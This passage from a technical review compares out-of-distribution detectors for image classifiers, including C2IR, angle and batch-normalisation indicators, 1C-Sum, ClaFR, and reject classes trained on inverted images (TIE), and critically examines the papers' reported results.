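5. Work out how much each layer matters from the optimisation that produced the images. At every step, take the weighted average of the gradients at the layer and divide it by the change in the class score since the previous step. Average the results over steps and images, then apply softmax across the layers to get weights $\alpha^c_l$.
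6. For a new image with predicted class $c$, compute
$$S(x) = \sum_l \alpha^c_l\, \big|\, m^c_l(x) - \bar m^c_l \,\big|.$$

Suppose a network has two layers with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the stored values for "cat" are 3 and 1. If a new image classified as a cat produces 4 and 3, its score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. The tester does steps 1 to 5 only once. After that, each new image needs one pass through the classifier and a little arithmetic.

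Reducing a layer to one number loses information. If two channels have equal weights and average 2 and 4 for cats, the stored value is 3. An image with activations of 4 and 2 also gives 3, so C2IR measures no deviation even though both channels differ from their averages by 2. Chen and colleagues derive their score from integral probability metrics, which compare two distributions using the function whose average differs most between them. C2IR uses only one function per class and layer, so it can miss differences that another function would reveal.

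Softmax makes the channel weights almost equal when the gradients are small. For example, gradients of 0.02 and −0.02 give weights of 51% and 49%. Step 5 divides by the change in class score, which may be close to zero late in the optimisation, so a single optimisation step can dominate the average. An implementation should skip optimisation steps where the score hardly changes and check that the layer weights look reasonable.

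### Results on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues tested C2IR on a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-10, using 2,500 synthetic images per class. The first four columns of results give AUROC. The last two give the share of OOD images rejected when the detector accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 images.

| OOD images | Softmax | ODIN | Energy | C2IR | Rejected, energy | Rejected, C2IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 94.92% | 95.43% | 96.37% | 98.69% | 76.17% | 88.95% |
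| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 95.60% | 93.68% | 96.94% | 98.45% | 81.07% | 92.37% |
| iSUN | 94.95% | 96.08% | 96.50% | 97.87% | 76.89% | 89.19% |
| LSUN, resized | 95.15% | 95.46% | 96.62% | 99.10% | 80.13% | 92.24% |
| LSUN, cropped | 93.52% | 89.59% | 94.84% | 98.32% | 56.55% | 86.85% |
| SVHN | 94.26% | 87.00% | 95.58% | 98.81% | 77.59% | 94.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.30% | 75.29% | 86.60% | 91.13% | 50.09% | 58.91% |
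| Average | 93.67% | 90.36% | 94.78% | 97.48% | 71.21% | 86.15% |

C2IR did best on all seven sets, but the average may make the problem look easier than it is in use. Five of the sets come from three collections (Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and iSUN), and Begon and Geurts warn that artefacts from resizing may help a detector. CIFAR-100 is probably a better guide to how C2IR would handle unfamiliar images that closely resemble the training data, and C2IR accepted 41% of the OOD images in that test. Its AUROC there was 3.8 points above that of the softmax score, which did slightly better than energy.

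These results come from the group that proposed the method, which used one network and one training dataset. I have not checked whether anyone else has replicated them.

### Other detectors fitted to the same images

Chen and colleagues also gave their synthetic images to three detectors that normally use real training images. For reference, they included a detector that had real ID and OOD images. It is based on Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the spread and correlation of the features. The table gives the AUROC for each detector.

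| Detector | Images available | Tiny ImageNet, resized | LSUN, resized | SVHN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Real ID and OOD | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| 1-D | Synthetic | 37.8% | 36.2% | 64.2% | 46.1% |
| G-ODIN | Synthetic | 53.9% | 62.8% | 79.4% | 65.4% |
| GRAM | Synthetic | 84.7% | 82.5% | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| C2IR | Synthetic | 98.7% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 98.9% |

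The average for 1-D is below chance, so it tended to rate real CIFAR-10 images as more unfamiliar than the OOD images. Chen and colleagues blame the difference in distribution between synthetic and real images. This is plausible, particularly for 1-D and G-ODIN, which change how the classifier learns, because a network trained only on synthetic images may well give high unfamiliarity scores to every real photograph.

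GRAM's result is more informative about the features of the synthetic images. GRAM multiplies the activations of pairs of channels and checks whether the products are within the range it found in the training images. Batch-normalisation statistics don't record how channels vary together, so matching them doesn't ensure that these products are realistic. Exaggerated synthetic activations could also make the accepted range too wide. C2IR, by contrast, uses only averages over many images, and the inversion loss directly constrains each channel's average. The images may therefore be accurate enough for class averages but not for ranges or for relationships between channels.

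GRAM can be a strong detector when it has real data. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. GRAM, which had the real training images, came second by average rank. This makes it more likely that the synthetic images caused GRAM's poor result in the CIFAR-10 test, though the datasets and networks differ too much to be sure.

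The table lacks two controls that would make the comparison more conclusive. The first is a run of 1-D, G-ODIN and GRAM on the same test with real training images, which would show how much each loses by using synthetic ones. The second is a run of C2IR with class averages from real images. The table also omits CIFAR-100, so it shows C2IR performing close to the Mahalanobis detector only on the easier sets.

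*Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) is a rough real-data counterpart to C2IR. It averages the features of real images for each class at several layers, then measures the cosine similarity between a new image's features and the closest class average at each layer. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the method reached an average AUROC of 95.00% over five OOD sets, compared with 90.75% for softmax. It weighted all layers equally, so gradient-based weights may not be essential.

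A tester could try the same score with synthetic images. The score keeps all the channels separate and uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the feature vector, so synthetic activations that were all too large by the same factor wouldn't change it. But the overshoot Dean and Sarkar observed was uneven, which would still distort the vector's direction. Gul and colleagues used only real images for their class averages, so this variant would need its own test.

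### Scores that need no synthetic images

Begon and Geurts measured several other quantities that a tester can read from the network alone. Two of them come from splitting the logit of the predicted class $k$ into a length and an angle:

$$z_k = \lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos\theta + b_k,$$

where $u$ is the feature vector and $\theta$ is its angle to the class's weight vector $w_k$. The norm indicator is $-\lVert u\rVert$, which treats images with short feature vectors as unfamiliar. The angle indicator is $1-\cos\theta$, which measures how poorly the features match the direction of the predicted class. A long feature vector can raise several logits at once, so the angle should be more informative.

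Batch-normalisation layers provide another group of indicators. The tester uses the stored statistics to standardise a new image's activations, then calculates each channel's mean $M_c$ and standard deviation $S_c$ over the image's positions. One indicator is the average of $M_c^2$ over all channels, and another is the average of $(S_c-1)^2$. A channel with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2 contributes 0.25 to the first and 0.04 to the second.

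Begon and Geurts compared these indicators on the same CIFAR-10 networks. The AUROCs below are for Tiny ImageNet, averaged over three training runs.

| Score | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-40 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 87.05% | 86.62% | 85.48% |
| Softmax at a temperature of 1,000 | 88.70% | 87.65% | 83.51% |
| Feature norm | 80.19% | 76.42% | 46.78% |
| Angle | 88.35% | 88.68% | 89.68% |
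| Batch-normalisation means | 34.21% | 48.94% | 42.67% |

The angle beat the softmax score by 1.3 to 4.2 points on all three networks. With DenseNet-121, the middle half of the cosines ranged from 0.61 to 0.73 for the CIFAR-10 test images and from 0.34 to 0.52 for the Tiny ImageNet images.

The batch-normalisation means did worse than chance at telling the two datasets apart because CIFAR-10 images tended to be further from the stored averages than Tiny ImageNet images. Pooling over classes, as in the example of cats and trucks, may explain this. This indicator separated CIFAR-10 from Gaussian noise almost perfectly, so it is useful for detecting gross faults, such as a broken sensor that might produce statistics unlike those of any photograph.

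Chen and colleagues ran the C2IR score with the stored averages in place of the synthetic class averages. The synthetic averages did better with every set of layer weights, including equal weights, random weights and the last hidden layer alone. Within C2IR, the synthetic averages therefore improve on the stored ones, but this comparison doesn't show that they improve on the angle.

### Combining the indicators in 1C-Sum

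Begon and Geurts combined fourteen of their indicators into one score, 1C-Sum, so that a tester wouldn't have to choose between them without data. The indicators have very different scales, so they first run images of uniform random noise through the network and record the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each indicator $h_i$. The score for a new image is then

$$H(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{14}\frac{h_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

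This puts the indicators on a common scale only for noise. An indicator that varies ten times as much on photographs as on noise can dominate the sum. For DenseNet-121, the median score was −138.5 for CIFAR-10 images and −96.9 for Tiny ImageNet, while noise images average 0 by construction.

Begon and Geurts used networks with publicly available weights for their ImageNet experiments. The table compares 1C-Sum with the softmax score and with a version of the angle that includes only features with positive weights for the predicted class. This version ignores evidence against the other classes, because such evidence can lead a network to predict "dog" for an image that looks little like a dog but even less like anything else.

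| OOD images | Softmax, ResNet-50 | Positive angle, ResNet-50 | 1C-Sum, ResNet-50 | 1C-Sum, WideResNet | 1C-Sum, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 93.87% | 99.87% | 100.00% | 99.94% | 99.99% |
| SVHN | 97.25% | 99.56% | 99.43% | 99.27% | 99.74% |
| MNIST | 91.65% | 99.51% | 99.62% | 99.94% | 99.78% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.99% | 98.23% | 93.28% | 97.56% | 97.63% |
| LSUN | 75.70% | 75.03% | 61.76% | 71.73% | 63.98% |
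| CIFAR-10 | 81.57% | 94.46% | 87.51% | 88.27% | 92.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.75% | 96.14% | 91.55% | 91.35% | 95.00% |

Begon and Geurts recommend 1C-Sum as a default because it was never far behind the best single indicator in their rankings. But on LSUN, which contains ordinary photographs of scenes, three of the four batch-normalisation indicators in the sum had AUROCs between 31% and 38% with ResNet-50, and including them made the sum perform worse. Averaged over the seven sets, the positive angle beat 1C-Sum by between 1 and 4 points on all three ImageNet networks. However, it did much worse than 1C-Sum for one CIFAR-10 network (80.42% against 87.49% on Tiny ImageNet), so it isn't a safe choice everywhere either.

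Most of the other OOD sets in the table are easy for an ImageNet classifier. The digits, clothes and CIFAR images are at most 32 pixels wide, and enlarging them to ImageNet size blurs them. The LSUN result is therefore the most relevant for a classifier that receives ordinary photographs. Even a detector trained on both ImageNet and LSUN reached only 85.18% with ResNet-50.

### Projecting features onto the classifier's weights

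Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a detector called ClaFR that uses only the last layer's weights and the features of the new image. The last layer responds to some directions in feature space and ignores others. ClaFR assumes that familiar images have most of their features in the directions that the layer uses:

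1. Put the class weight vectors into a matrix $W$ and compute its singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much they contribute to $W$.
2. Keep the top directions whose singular values add up to about 90% of the total. Call the matrix of these directions $U_M$.
3. Divide the new image's feature vector by its length to get $\hat u$.
4. Compute $\lVert \hat u\, U_M\rVert$, the length of the part of $\hat u$ that lies in the chosen directions. A low value means the image is unfamiliar.

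For example, suppose there are three feature directions and $U_M$ contains the first two. The feature vector (3, 4, 0) normalizes to (0.6, 0.8, 0) and scores 1. The feature vector (6, 0, 8) normalizes to (0.6, 0, 0.8) and scores 0.6, so it looks less familiar.

The division in step 3 is essential, so an implementation should use the normalised vector in the score. The paper's pseudocode computes that vector but then uses the original one. Without the division, the two example vectors would score 5 and 6, reversing their order. The simplified score also matches the reconstruction error it is derived from only if all feature vectors have the same length.

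On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues compared ClaFR with other detectors on five OOD sets. A few of their published averages don't match the individual results, so the averages below are recomputed.

| Network | Score | Average AUROC | Average FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Softmax | 81.95% | 57.96% |
| ResNet-50 | Energy | 85.01% | 49.77% |
| ResNet-50 | ClaFR | 89.22% | 41.82% |
| MobileNet-v2 | Softmax | 73.35% | 78.12% |
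| MobileNet-v2 | Energy | 75.05% | 71.47% |
| MobileNet-v2 | ClaFR | 83.64% | 54.22% |

The MobileNet results are more relevant to someone who downloads a classifier, because MobileNet used its official pre-trained weights. Wang and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 themselves with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of each class together and may help a detector that relies on feature directions. On ImageNet-O, the hardest set, ClaFR still accepted 72% of the OOD images with ResNet-50 and 84% with MobileNet.

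The choice of OOD images may also distort these figures. Wang and colleagues say that none of their five sets shares categories with ImageNet. But *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) found severe problems in most of the OOD sets commonly used for ImageNet. In some, more than half of the images contained objects from ImageNet classes. The benchmark counts accepting such an image as an error, even though the detector may be correct to accept it.

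A single literature search for data-free detectors from 2025 and 2026 found only one that had been tested on ImageNet, ClaFR, and those tests didn't include a vision transformer. The search could easily have missed others.

### Comparing the detectors

The AUROCs reported for C2IR (91.13%) and ClaFR (93.62%) are not directly comparable, even though both papers tested a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. The energy score, which uses the same formula in both papers, got 86.60% in the C2IR paper and 92.37% in the ClaFR paper. Wang and colleagues trained the ClaFR network with a contrastive loss for 1,000 passes through the data, which probably made the images easier to separate with any detector. In that test, ClaFR's AUROC was only 1.25 points higher than the energy score's, and ClaFR accepted slightly more OOD images at the 95% threshold (39.95% against 39.59%).

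The same problem affects comparisons between C2IR and the indicators from Begon and Geurts. The softmax score got 94.92% on resized Tiny ImageNet images in Chen and colleagues' test, while Begon and Geurts got 87.05% for Tiny ImageNet with their ResNet-50. A fair comparison would run C2IR, the angle, 1C-Sum and ClaFR on the same network and images, but none of the three papers does this. The evidence therefore shows that C2IR can beat softmax and energy on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but not that a detector needs synthetic images to do so.

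The way a developer trained the classifier also affects which detector works best. In the study by Krumpl and colleagues, the combination of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either factor explained alone. Training methods that blend images or otherwise discourage overconfidence tended to narrow the range of top logits, which hurts scores that depend on them. A more accurate classifier also isn't necessarily better at recognising unfamiliar images. When Begon and Geurts kept training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 after it reached 97.5% training accuracy, its test accuracy rose from 93.49% to 94.11%, but the AUROC of the temperature-1,000 score on Gaussian noise fell from 97.28% to 83.17%.

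### Choosing a score

For a convolutional network, the angle is a good first choice because it takes almost no computation and did consistently well on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the positive angle or ClaFR is more promising. The tester should keep the softmax score alongside them to catch ambiguous images, because a detector of unfamiliar images may be no help with familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. When Begon and Geurts used their indicators to find CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, softmax had an AUROC of 93.13%, the angle 90.73% and the batch-normalisation means 29.77%. Krumpl and colleagues found a similar contrast, with 84.75% for softmax and 50.03% for GRAM.

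C2IR is worth adding when the network has batch-normalisation layers and few classes. Generating 2,500 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about 3,000 hours on one V100 chip, at the faster rate that Yin and colleagues reported. Fewer images may be enough to estimate an average. With 100 independent images per class, the random error in each average would be a tenth of the standard deviation instead of a fiftieth, and generation would take about five days. More images wouldn't correct a consistent difference between synthetic and real activations.

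Vision transformers usually lack batch-normalisation layers, which rules out C2IR as published. Softmax, energy, the angle and ClaFR need only the features and the last linear layer, so they would run on a transformer, though the data-free results above all come from convolutional networks. The positive angle is harder to justify for transformers because it assumes non-negative features, which a ReLU guarantees, and transformer features are often negative.

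If the tester can collect some labeled real images that clearly belong to the known classes, the class averages of Gul and colleagues are a natural replacement for C2IR's synthetic ones. If the images are unlabeled, the tester could fit a Mahalanobis detector to the features of all of them together. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley and Culbertson, 2026) tested this on unmodified pretrained networks in 59 pairings of network and task, across vision and language, and found that the choice of detector mattered less as the networks got larger. If the images come from deployment, the tester should remove unfamiliar ones before fitting, because otherwise the detector will learn to treat them as normal.

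## Training a classifier to reject its own generated inputs

A developer who still has the training images can build a reject option into the classifier. For a ten-class problem, the developer adds an eleventh output, the reject class, and trains it on images that belong to none of the ten. The classifier then rejects an image whenever the eleventh output is the largest. The developer can collect the extra training images or generate them by inverting the classifier. Many inverted images look nothing like the class that the classifier assigns them to, and retraining on them might correct these mistakes.

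In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues took evolved images that had fooled their networks, put them in a new class, and retrained the network. They then evolved more images against the retrained network and added those to the same class for the next round. After 15 rounds on MNIST, evolution still found unrecognisable images that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence, although fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. That round used 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as an ordinary class had, and retraining didn't help without this imbalance.

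The ImageNet network had partly learned to recognise the image generator. When Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 70 recognisable pictures from a website that used the same kind of generator, it put 45 of them in the reject class. A reject class trained on generated images may therefore work well on other images from that generator but miss real photographs of unfamiliar things.

### Where the outliers should lie

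Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, asked which outliers are most useful for training. Their main method has no reject class. It trains the classifier to be unsure about outliers, using what they call the confidence loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(x))\big].$$

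Here $\mathcal{U}$ gives every class the same probability, and $\beta$ weights the penalty. The second term is zero when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes, so a threshold on the top probability can then reject the outlier.

Lee and colleagues illustrated the problem with two classes of points in a square 100 units wide. When trained with 100 outliers scattered over the whole square, the classifier remained overconfident just outside the two classes. With 100 outliers from a central square 40 units wide, it was confident only on the classes themselves. The smaller square has 16% of the area, so the outliers around the data were about six times as dense. Images have thousands of dimensions, and no practical number of outliers could fill the whole space. They therefore recommended outliers close to the training data and hoped the effect would spread outwards.

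To make such outliers, they trained a generator to produce images that the classifier would classify with low confidence and that a second network could not distinguish from real ones. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier with these outliers raised the share of LSUN images rejected at 95% ID acceptance from 14.0% to 39.1%. Using real SVHN house numbers as the outliers instead gave only 10.5%.

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues tested a reject class trained on the same SVHN house numbers. It caught 99.6% of the SVHN test images but 0.0% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and Gaussian noise. The AUROC for noise was 0.1%, meaning the classifier almost always rated noise as more in-distribution than a real CIFAR-10 photograph. Lee and colleagues attributed the failure to overfitting to the training outliers and preferred the confidence loss. However, a classifier trained with that loss and SVHN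 outliers caught only about 10% of the Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images and 3% of the noise.

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained small networks on two clusters of points with outliers placed close around them, then tested the networks on points from a much larger square. The network trained with the confidence loss was highly confident about many distant points, while the network with a reject class rejected them.

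The difference comes from how logits behave far from the data. Suppose two class logits tie at an outlier 3 units from the data, as the confidence loss requires. If one of them then rises by 0.1 per unit more than the other, its lead at 50 units is 4.7 and its probability is 99.1%. Being unsure near the data doesn't prevent this. A reject logit has to overtake the others between the data and the outliers, so it is rising faster than they are where it passes them, and it stays ahead if the logits continue in straight lines. Vernekar and colleagues could not guarantee that training produces such a network. Pixel values are also bounded, while their test points were not. When they scattered the training outliers over the whole square, both methods worked.

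They also found that Lee and colleagues' generator covered only part of the boundary around the data. In the original demonstration, the classifier had already trained on outliers in the right places, which guided where the generator put its own. Without those outliers, the generated points were close to the data but left gaps along the boundary.

In a second paper, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) tried to fill the gaps deliberately. They assumed that real images lie on a manifold, a thin surface within the space of all possible images. They argued that enclosing the data requires outliers both just off this surface and on it, beyond the edge of the training data. They learned the surface with a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and reconstructs it given its class.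 For MNIST, it described each image's 784 pixels with 8 numbers, leaving 776 perpendicular directions off the surface. To make outliers off the surface, they moved a real digit in a random one of these directions, which mostly changed its background. To make outliers on the surface, they decoded points in the compressed space at the distance from the centre that enclosed 95% of the training data, which changed the digit's shape.

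With these outliers in a reject class, an MNIST classifier accepted 1.6% of handwritten letters at 95% ID acceptance, compared with 25.7% for ODIN. The advantage disappeared when the unfamiliar images were very similar to the familiar ones, as when a classifier trained on the digits 0 to 4 accepted 23.0% of the digits 5 to 9, compared with 20.4% for ODIN and 18.2% for the plain softmax score. On the same split of Fashion-MNIST, however, the method accepted 19.7%, compared with 29.2% for ODIN. All these tests used small greyscale images, and Vernekar and colleagues chose some settings by their performance on one of the OOD sets.

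### What a reject class estimates

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what a reject class would learn with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. Its probability for an image $x$ is

$$p(\text{reject}\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\pi_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \pi_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of the familiar images and the training outliers, and $\pi_{\text{in}}$ and $\pi_{\text{out}}$ are their shares of the training set. With equal shares, an image four times as common among the outliers gets a reject probability of 80%. For an image that occurs in neither group, both densities are zero and the formula has no value, so the network's answer depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

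This helps explain the 0.0% in Lee and colleagues' test. The network had learned to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, which did not require it to reject a picture of a bedroom. The same point explains why noise alone makes a poor reject class. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that telling certain photographs from uniform noise is unlikely to teach a network much about other photographs.

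The analysis also gives two ways to score an image: the reject probability and the largest probability among the known classes. The second equals the probability that the image is familiar multiplied by the classifier's confidence in the best known class, assuming the image is familiar. For example, if those values are 80% and 50%, the score is 40%. This score depends less on the choice of training outliers, because a high value requires both a low reject probability and a confident prediction among the known classes.

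In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the reject class and the confidence loss performed similarly when trained identically. The choice of outliers probably matters more than the form of the loss.

### The Network Inversion loop

Suhail, Shaik and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take their outliers from the classifier while it is still training:

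1. Add a reject class to the classifier and fill it with Gaussian noise.
2. Train the classifier for one epoch (one pass through the data) on the real images and the reject class together.
3. Train a generator to invert the current classifier, and generate images for every output.
4. Add all the generated images to the reject class.
5. Repeat from step 2, adjusting the class weights in the loss because the reject class keeps growing.

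Early on, the generated images look like noise. Each epoch should teach the classifier to reject the last set, so the generator has to find different images that still get a known label. The goal is a classifier whose inversions look like its training data because it rejects everything else. Nguyen and colleagues' MNIST result gives reason to doubt that such a loop always reaches this goal, although they generated images differently and retrained far less often.

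Suhail and colleagues tested the loop on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, training a classifier on each dataset and using the other three as OOD images. The classifiers assigned between 76.6% and 90.2% of the OOD images to the reject class. The CIFAR-10 classifier rejected 80.8% of SVHN images and labelled 84.5% of its own test images correctly.

### How TIE chooses which images to reject

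If the loop succeeds, some generated images will resemble real ones, and putting them in the reject class in step 4 teaches the classifier to reject real images too. TIE (Training–Inversion–Exclusion), a later version of the loop, moves only the images the classifier is uncertain about to the reject class. Suhail and colleagues treat these images as incoherent, and the ones it classifies confidently as prototypes of their class.

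For a classifier with $n$ known classes and a reject class, TIE measures uncertainty as

$$\mathrm{UE}(p) = 1 - \frac{\lVert p - u\rVert^2}{\lVert e_k - u\rVert^2},$$

where $u$ gives all $n+1$ outputs the same probability and $e_k$ gives the predicted class $k$ a probability of 1. The fraction compares the output's squared distance from complete uncertainty with the largest distance possible. The formula simplifies to

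$$\mathrm{UE}(p) = \frac{n+1}{n}\Big(1 - \sum_i p_i^2\Big).$$

Suppose a network has 11 outputs, one with a probability of 0.9 and ten with 0.01 each. The squared probabilities sum to $0.81 + 10 \times 0.0001 = 0.811$, so the uncertainty is $1.1 \times 0.189$, or about 0.21. An even split between two classes gives 0.55, and 11 equal probabilities give 1.

After each epoch, TIE computes this value for every training image and sets the threshold at the mean plus 0.5 standard deviations. It moves generated images with values above the threshold to the reject class. The threshold falls as the classifier's confidence on its training images rises.

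The threshold can be quite strict. Suppose 95% of training images have an uncertainty of 0.01 and the other 5% have 0.5. The mean is then 0.035 and the standard deviation 0.107, so the threshold is about 0.088. A generated image exceeds it if its top probability is below about 96%, so the earlier example, at 90%, would go to the reject class.

TIE's generator may rarely produce an image certain enough that TIE wouldn't move it. With the published weights for the KL and cross-entropy terms, an image that satisfied both as well as possible would typically have a top probability of about 94% and an uncertainty of about 0.13, so TIE would still move it at a threshold of 0.088. The rule might therefore be closer to "move everything" than its description suggests, but Suhail and colleagues don't report what share of generated images TIE moves late in training.

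A more basic weakness of selecting by uncertainty is that TIE leaves confidently classified images out of the reject class. The work on confidently classified counterfeits found that a generated image can look like nothing in the training set and still get near-total confidence. Such images are arguably the ones that most need to be in the reject class, since a threshold on confidence won't catch them either. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (Sricharan and Srivastava, 2018) took the opposite approach and trained a generator to find outliers that the classifier labels confidently. A developer could combine the two approaches by also moving confident images that people cannot recognise into the reject class, though checking them by eye in every epoch would be slow.

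TIE's printed algorithm sets each class's weight in the loss to its share of the training set, which would make the class imbalance worse. If the reject class holds 80% of the images and each known class 2%, each reject image would get 40 times the weight of a known one. Weights inversely proportional to the shares would have the balancing effect the paper describes.

### Results with the reject class

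Suhail and colleagues trained TIE on six datasets for 20 epochs each, adding about 1,000 generated images per class to the reject class in every epoch. The total was roughly 200,000 generated images for CIFAR-10, compared with 50,000 real ones, and about 2 million for CIFAR-100. The baseline was the same kind of classifier with a reject class that contained only the original noise.

These are the results for the classifier trained on CIFAR-10:

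| OOD images | Sent to the reject class, TIE | Sent to the reject class, fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 46.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95.7% | 36.8% |
| SVHN | 88.2% | 25.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.6% | 39.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 81.4% | 37.0% |

Adding generated images to the training data improved out-of-distribution (OOD) detection for every pair of datasets. It did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 85.5% with the generated images and 84.7% without them. The results on the near-OOD sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, are the most informative.

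The figures do not include the share of familiar images that the classifier wrongly rejects. It gave the wrong answer for 14.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and an unknown share of these went to the reject class. The same table could come from a classifier that wrongly rejects 1% of familiar images or from a much less useful one that rejects 14%. On Tiny ImageNet, where accuracy was 54.8%, false rejections could be as high as 45%.

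TIE also did better than the earlier loop. Over the 12 pairs of datasets that both papers tested, the average share sent to the reject class rose from 83.9% to 93.6%. The share fell for only one pair, where the Fashion-MNIST classifier rejected 85.2% of MNIST digits instead of 90.2%. Moving only uncertain images may explain the improvement, but the networks or settings may also have differed, and neither paper tried both rules on the same network.

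A plot of TIE's features on MNIST shows the reject class growing in the centre, with the ten digits in clusters around it. Vernekar and colleagues wanted the reject class to surround the data instead. Reducing many dimensions to two distorts distances, so the plot can't show whether the reject class encloses the digits. But it is consistent with a reject class that mainly fills the space between known classes, where we would expect uncertain images.

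### Images that escape the reject class

TIE has a second stage for OOD images that the classifier assigns to a known class. It rejects images whose uncertainty score is above a threshold. Suhail and colleagues compared four scores: their own uncertainty estimate, ODIN, energy and Mahalanobis distance. They report the share of OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

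This table is easy to misread because it covers only the OOD images that escaped the reject class. A high figure can therefore go with a small number of accepted images. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, multiplying the share that escapes by the share that the best score still accepts gives the overall result:

| OOD images | Escape the reject class | Of these, accepted by the best score | Pass both stages |
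|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.2% | 12.2% (Mahalanobis) | 0.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.3% | 53.1% (Mahalanobis) | 2.3% |
| SVHN | 11.8% | 57.6% (energy) | 6.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.4% | 66.2% (ODIN) | 10.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 18.6% | 66.6% (ODIN) | 12.4% |

About 11% of all CIFAR-100 images therefore pass both of TIE's stages. C2IR accepted 41% in its own test, but the two results are not comparable because C2IR's threshold rejected exactly 5% of familiar images, while TIE's two stages together may have rejected anywhere from about 5% to 19%.

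The paper's abstract reports near-perfect detection for classifiers trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. That holds for MNIST with Mahalanobis distance, which accepted an average of 0.18% of the escaped images. For the Fashion-MNIST classifier, it accepted an average of 3.0% of escaped images, and 8.8% of escaped MNIST digits. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, Mahalanobis distance accepted 94.5% of escaped CIFAR-100 images, about as many as a random score would.

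No score was reliably best. With a classifier trained on SVHN, Mahalanobis distance accepted 4.7% of escaped MNIST images and 79.3% of escaped CIFAR-10 images. The energy score accepted 99.1% of the MNIST images and 20.2% of the CIFAR-10 images. The last column of the table is somewhat optimistic, because a developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar images to expect can't pick the best score for each.

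The evaluation may be pessimistic in another respect. Before scoring the escaped images, Suhail and colleagues discarded the reject output and rescaled the others to add up to one. Suppose an image gets 50% for cat, 5% for dog and 45% for the reject class. It escapes because cat has the largest probability. After rescaling, cat has 91%, and the uncertainty falls from 0.60 to 0.18, so the score no longer reflects how close the classifier came to rejecting the image. TIE's algorithm keeps that information by applying its uncertainty formula to all 11 outputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues' second score would also keep it. Developers would do better to score images as the algorithm does than as the evaluation did.

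### The claim of a clear confidence threshold

In the paper on the earlier loop, Suhail and colleagues make a much stronger claim about OOD images that don't reach the reject class. They say that the classifier gives even the most confidently misclassified of these images less confidence than the least confidently classified familiar image. If so, a single confidence threshold could accept every familiar image and reject all the remaining OOD images. *Network Inversion and Its Applications* had made the same claim without a table of results to support it. The later paper has a table, but it only shows how many images reach the reject class, and the paper leaves the search for a threshold to future work.

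TIE's results don't show such a separation. If it existed, a good confidence score set to accept 95% of ID images would accept none of the escaped images. TIE's uncertainty estimate accepted some in all 30 pairs of datasets, from 7.5% of escaped Fashion-MNIST images with the MNIST classifier to 96.2% of escaped MNIST images with the SVHN classifier. ODIN's score, which is closer to plain softmax confidence, also accepted some in every pair.

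This doesn't directly refute the claim, because TIE differs from the earlier loop and its evaluation discarded the reject output. But the claim was already improbable. In the earlier paper, the CIFAR-10 classifier failed to reject 19.2% of SVHN images, or about 5,000 if the test used the standard SVHN test set. For the claim to hold, the classifier would have to assign every one of those images lower confidence than the most ambiguous CIFAR-10 photograph, even though it got 15.5% of its own test images wrong. A developer would need to measure whether there is a clean gap in confidence before relying on one.

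### What the tests leave open

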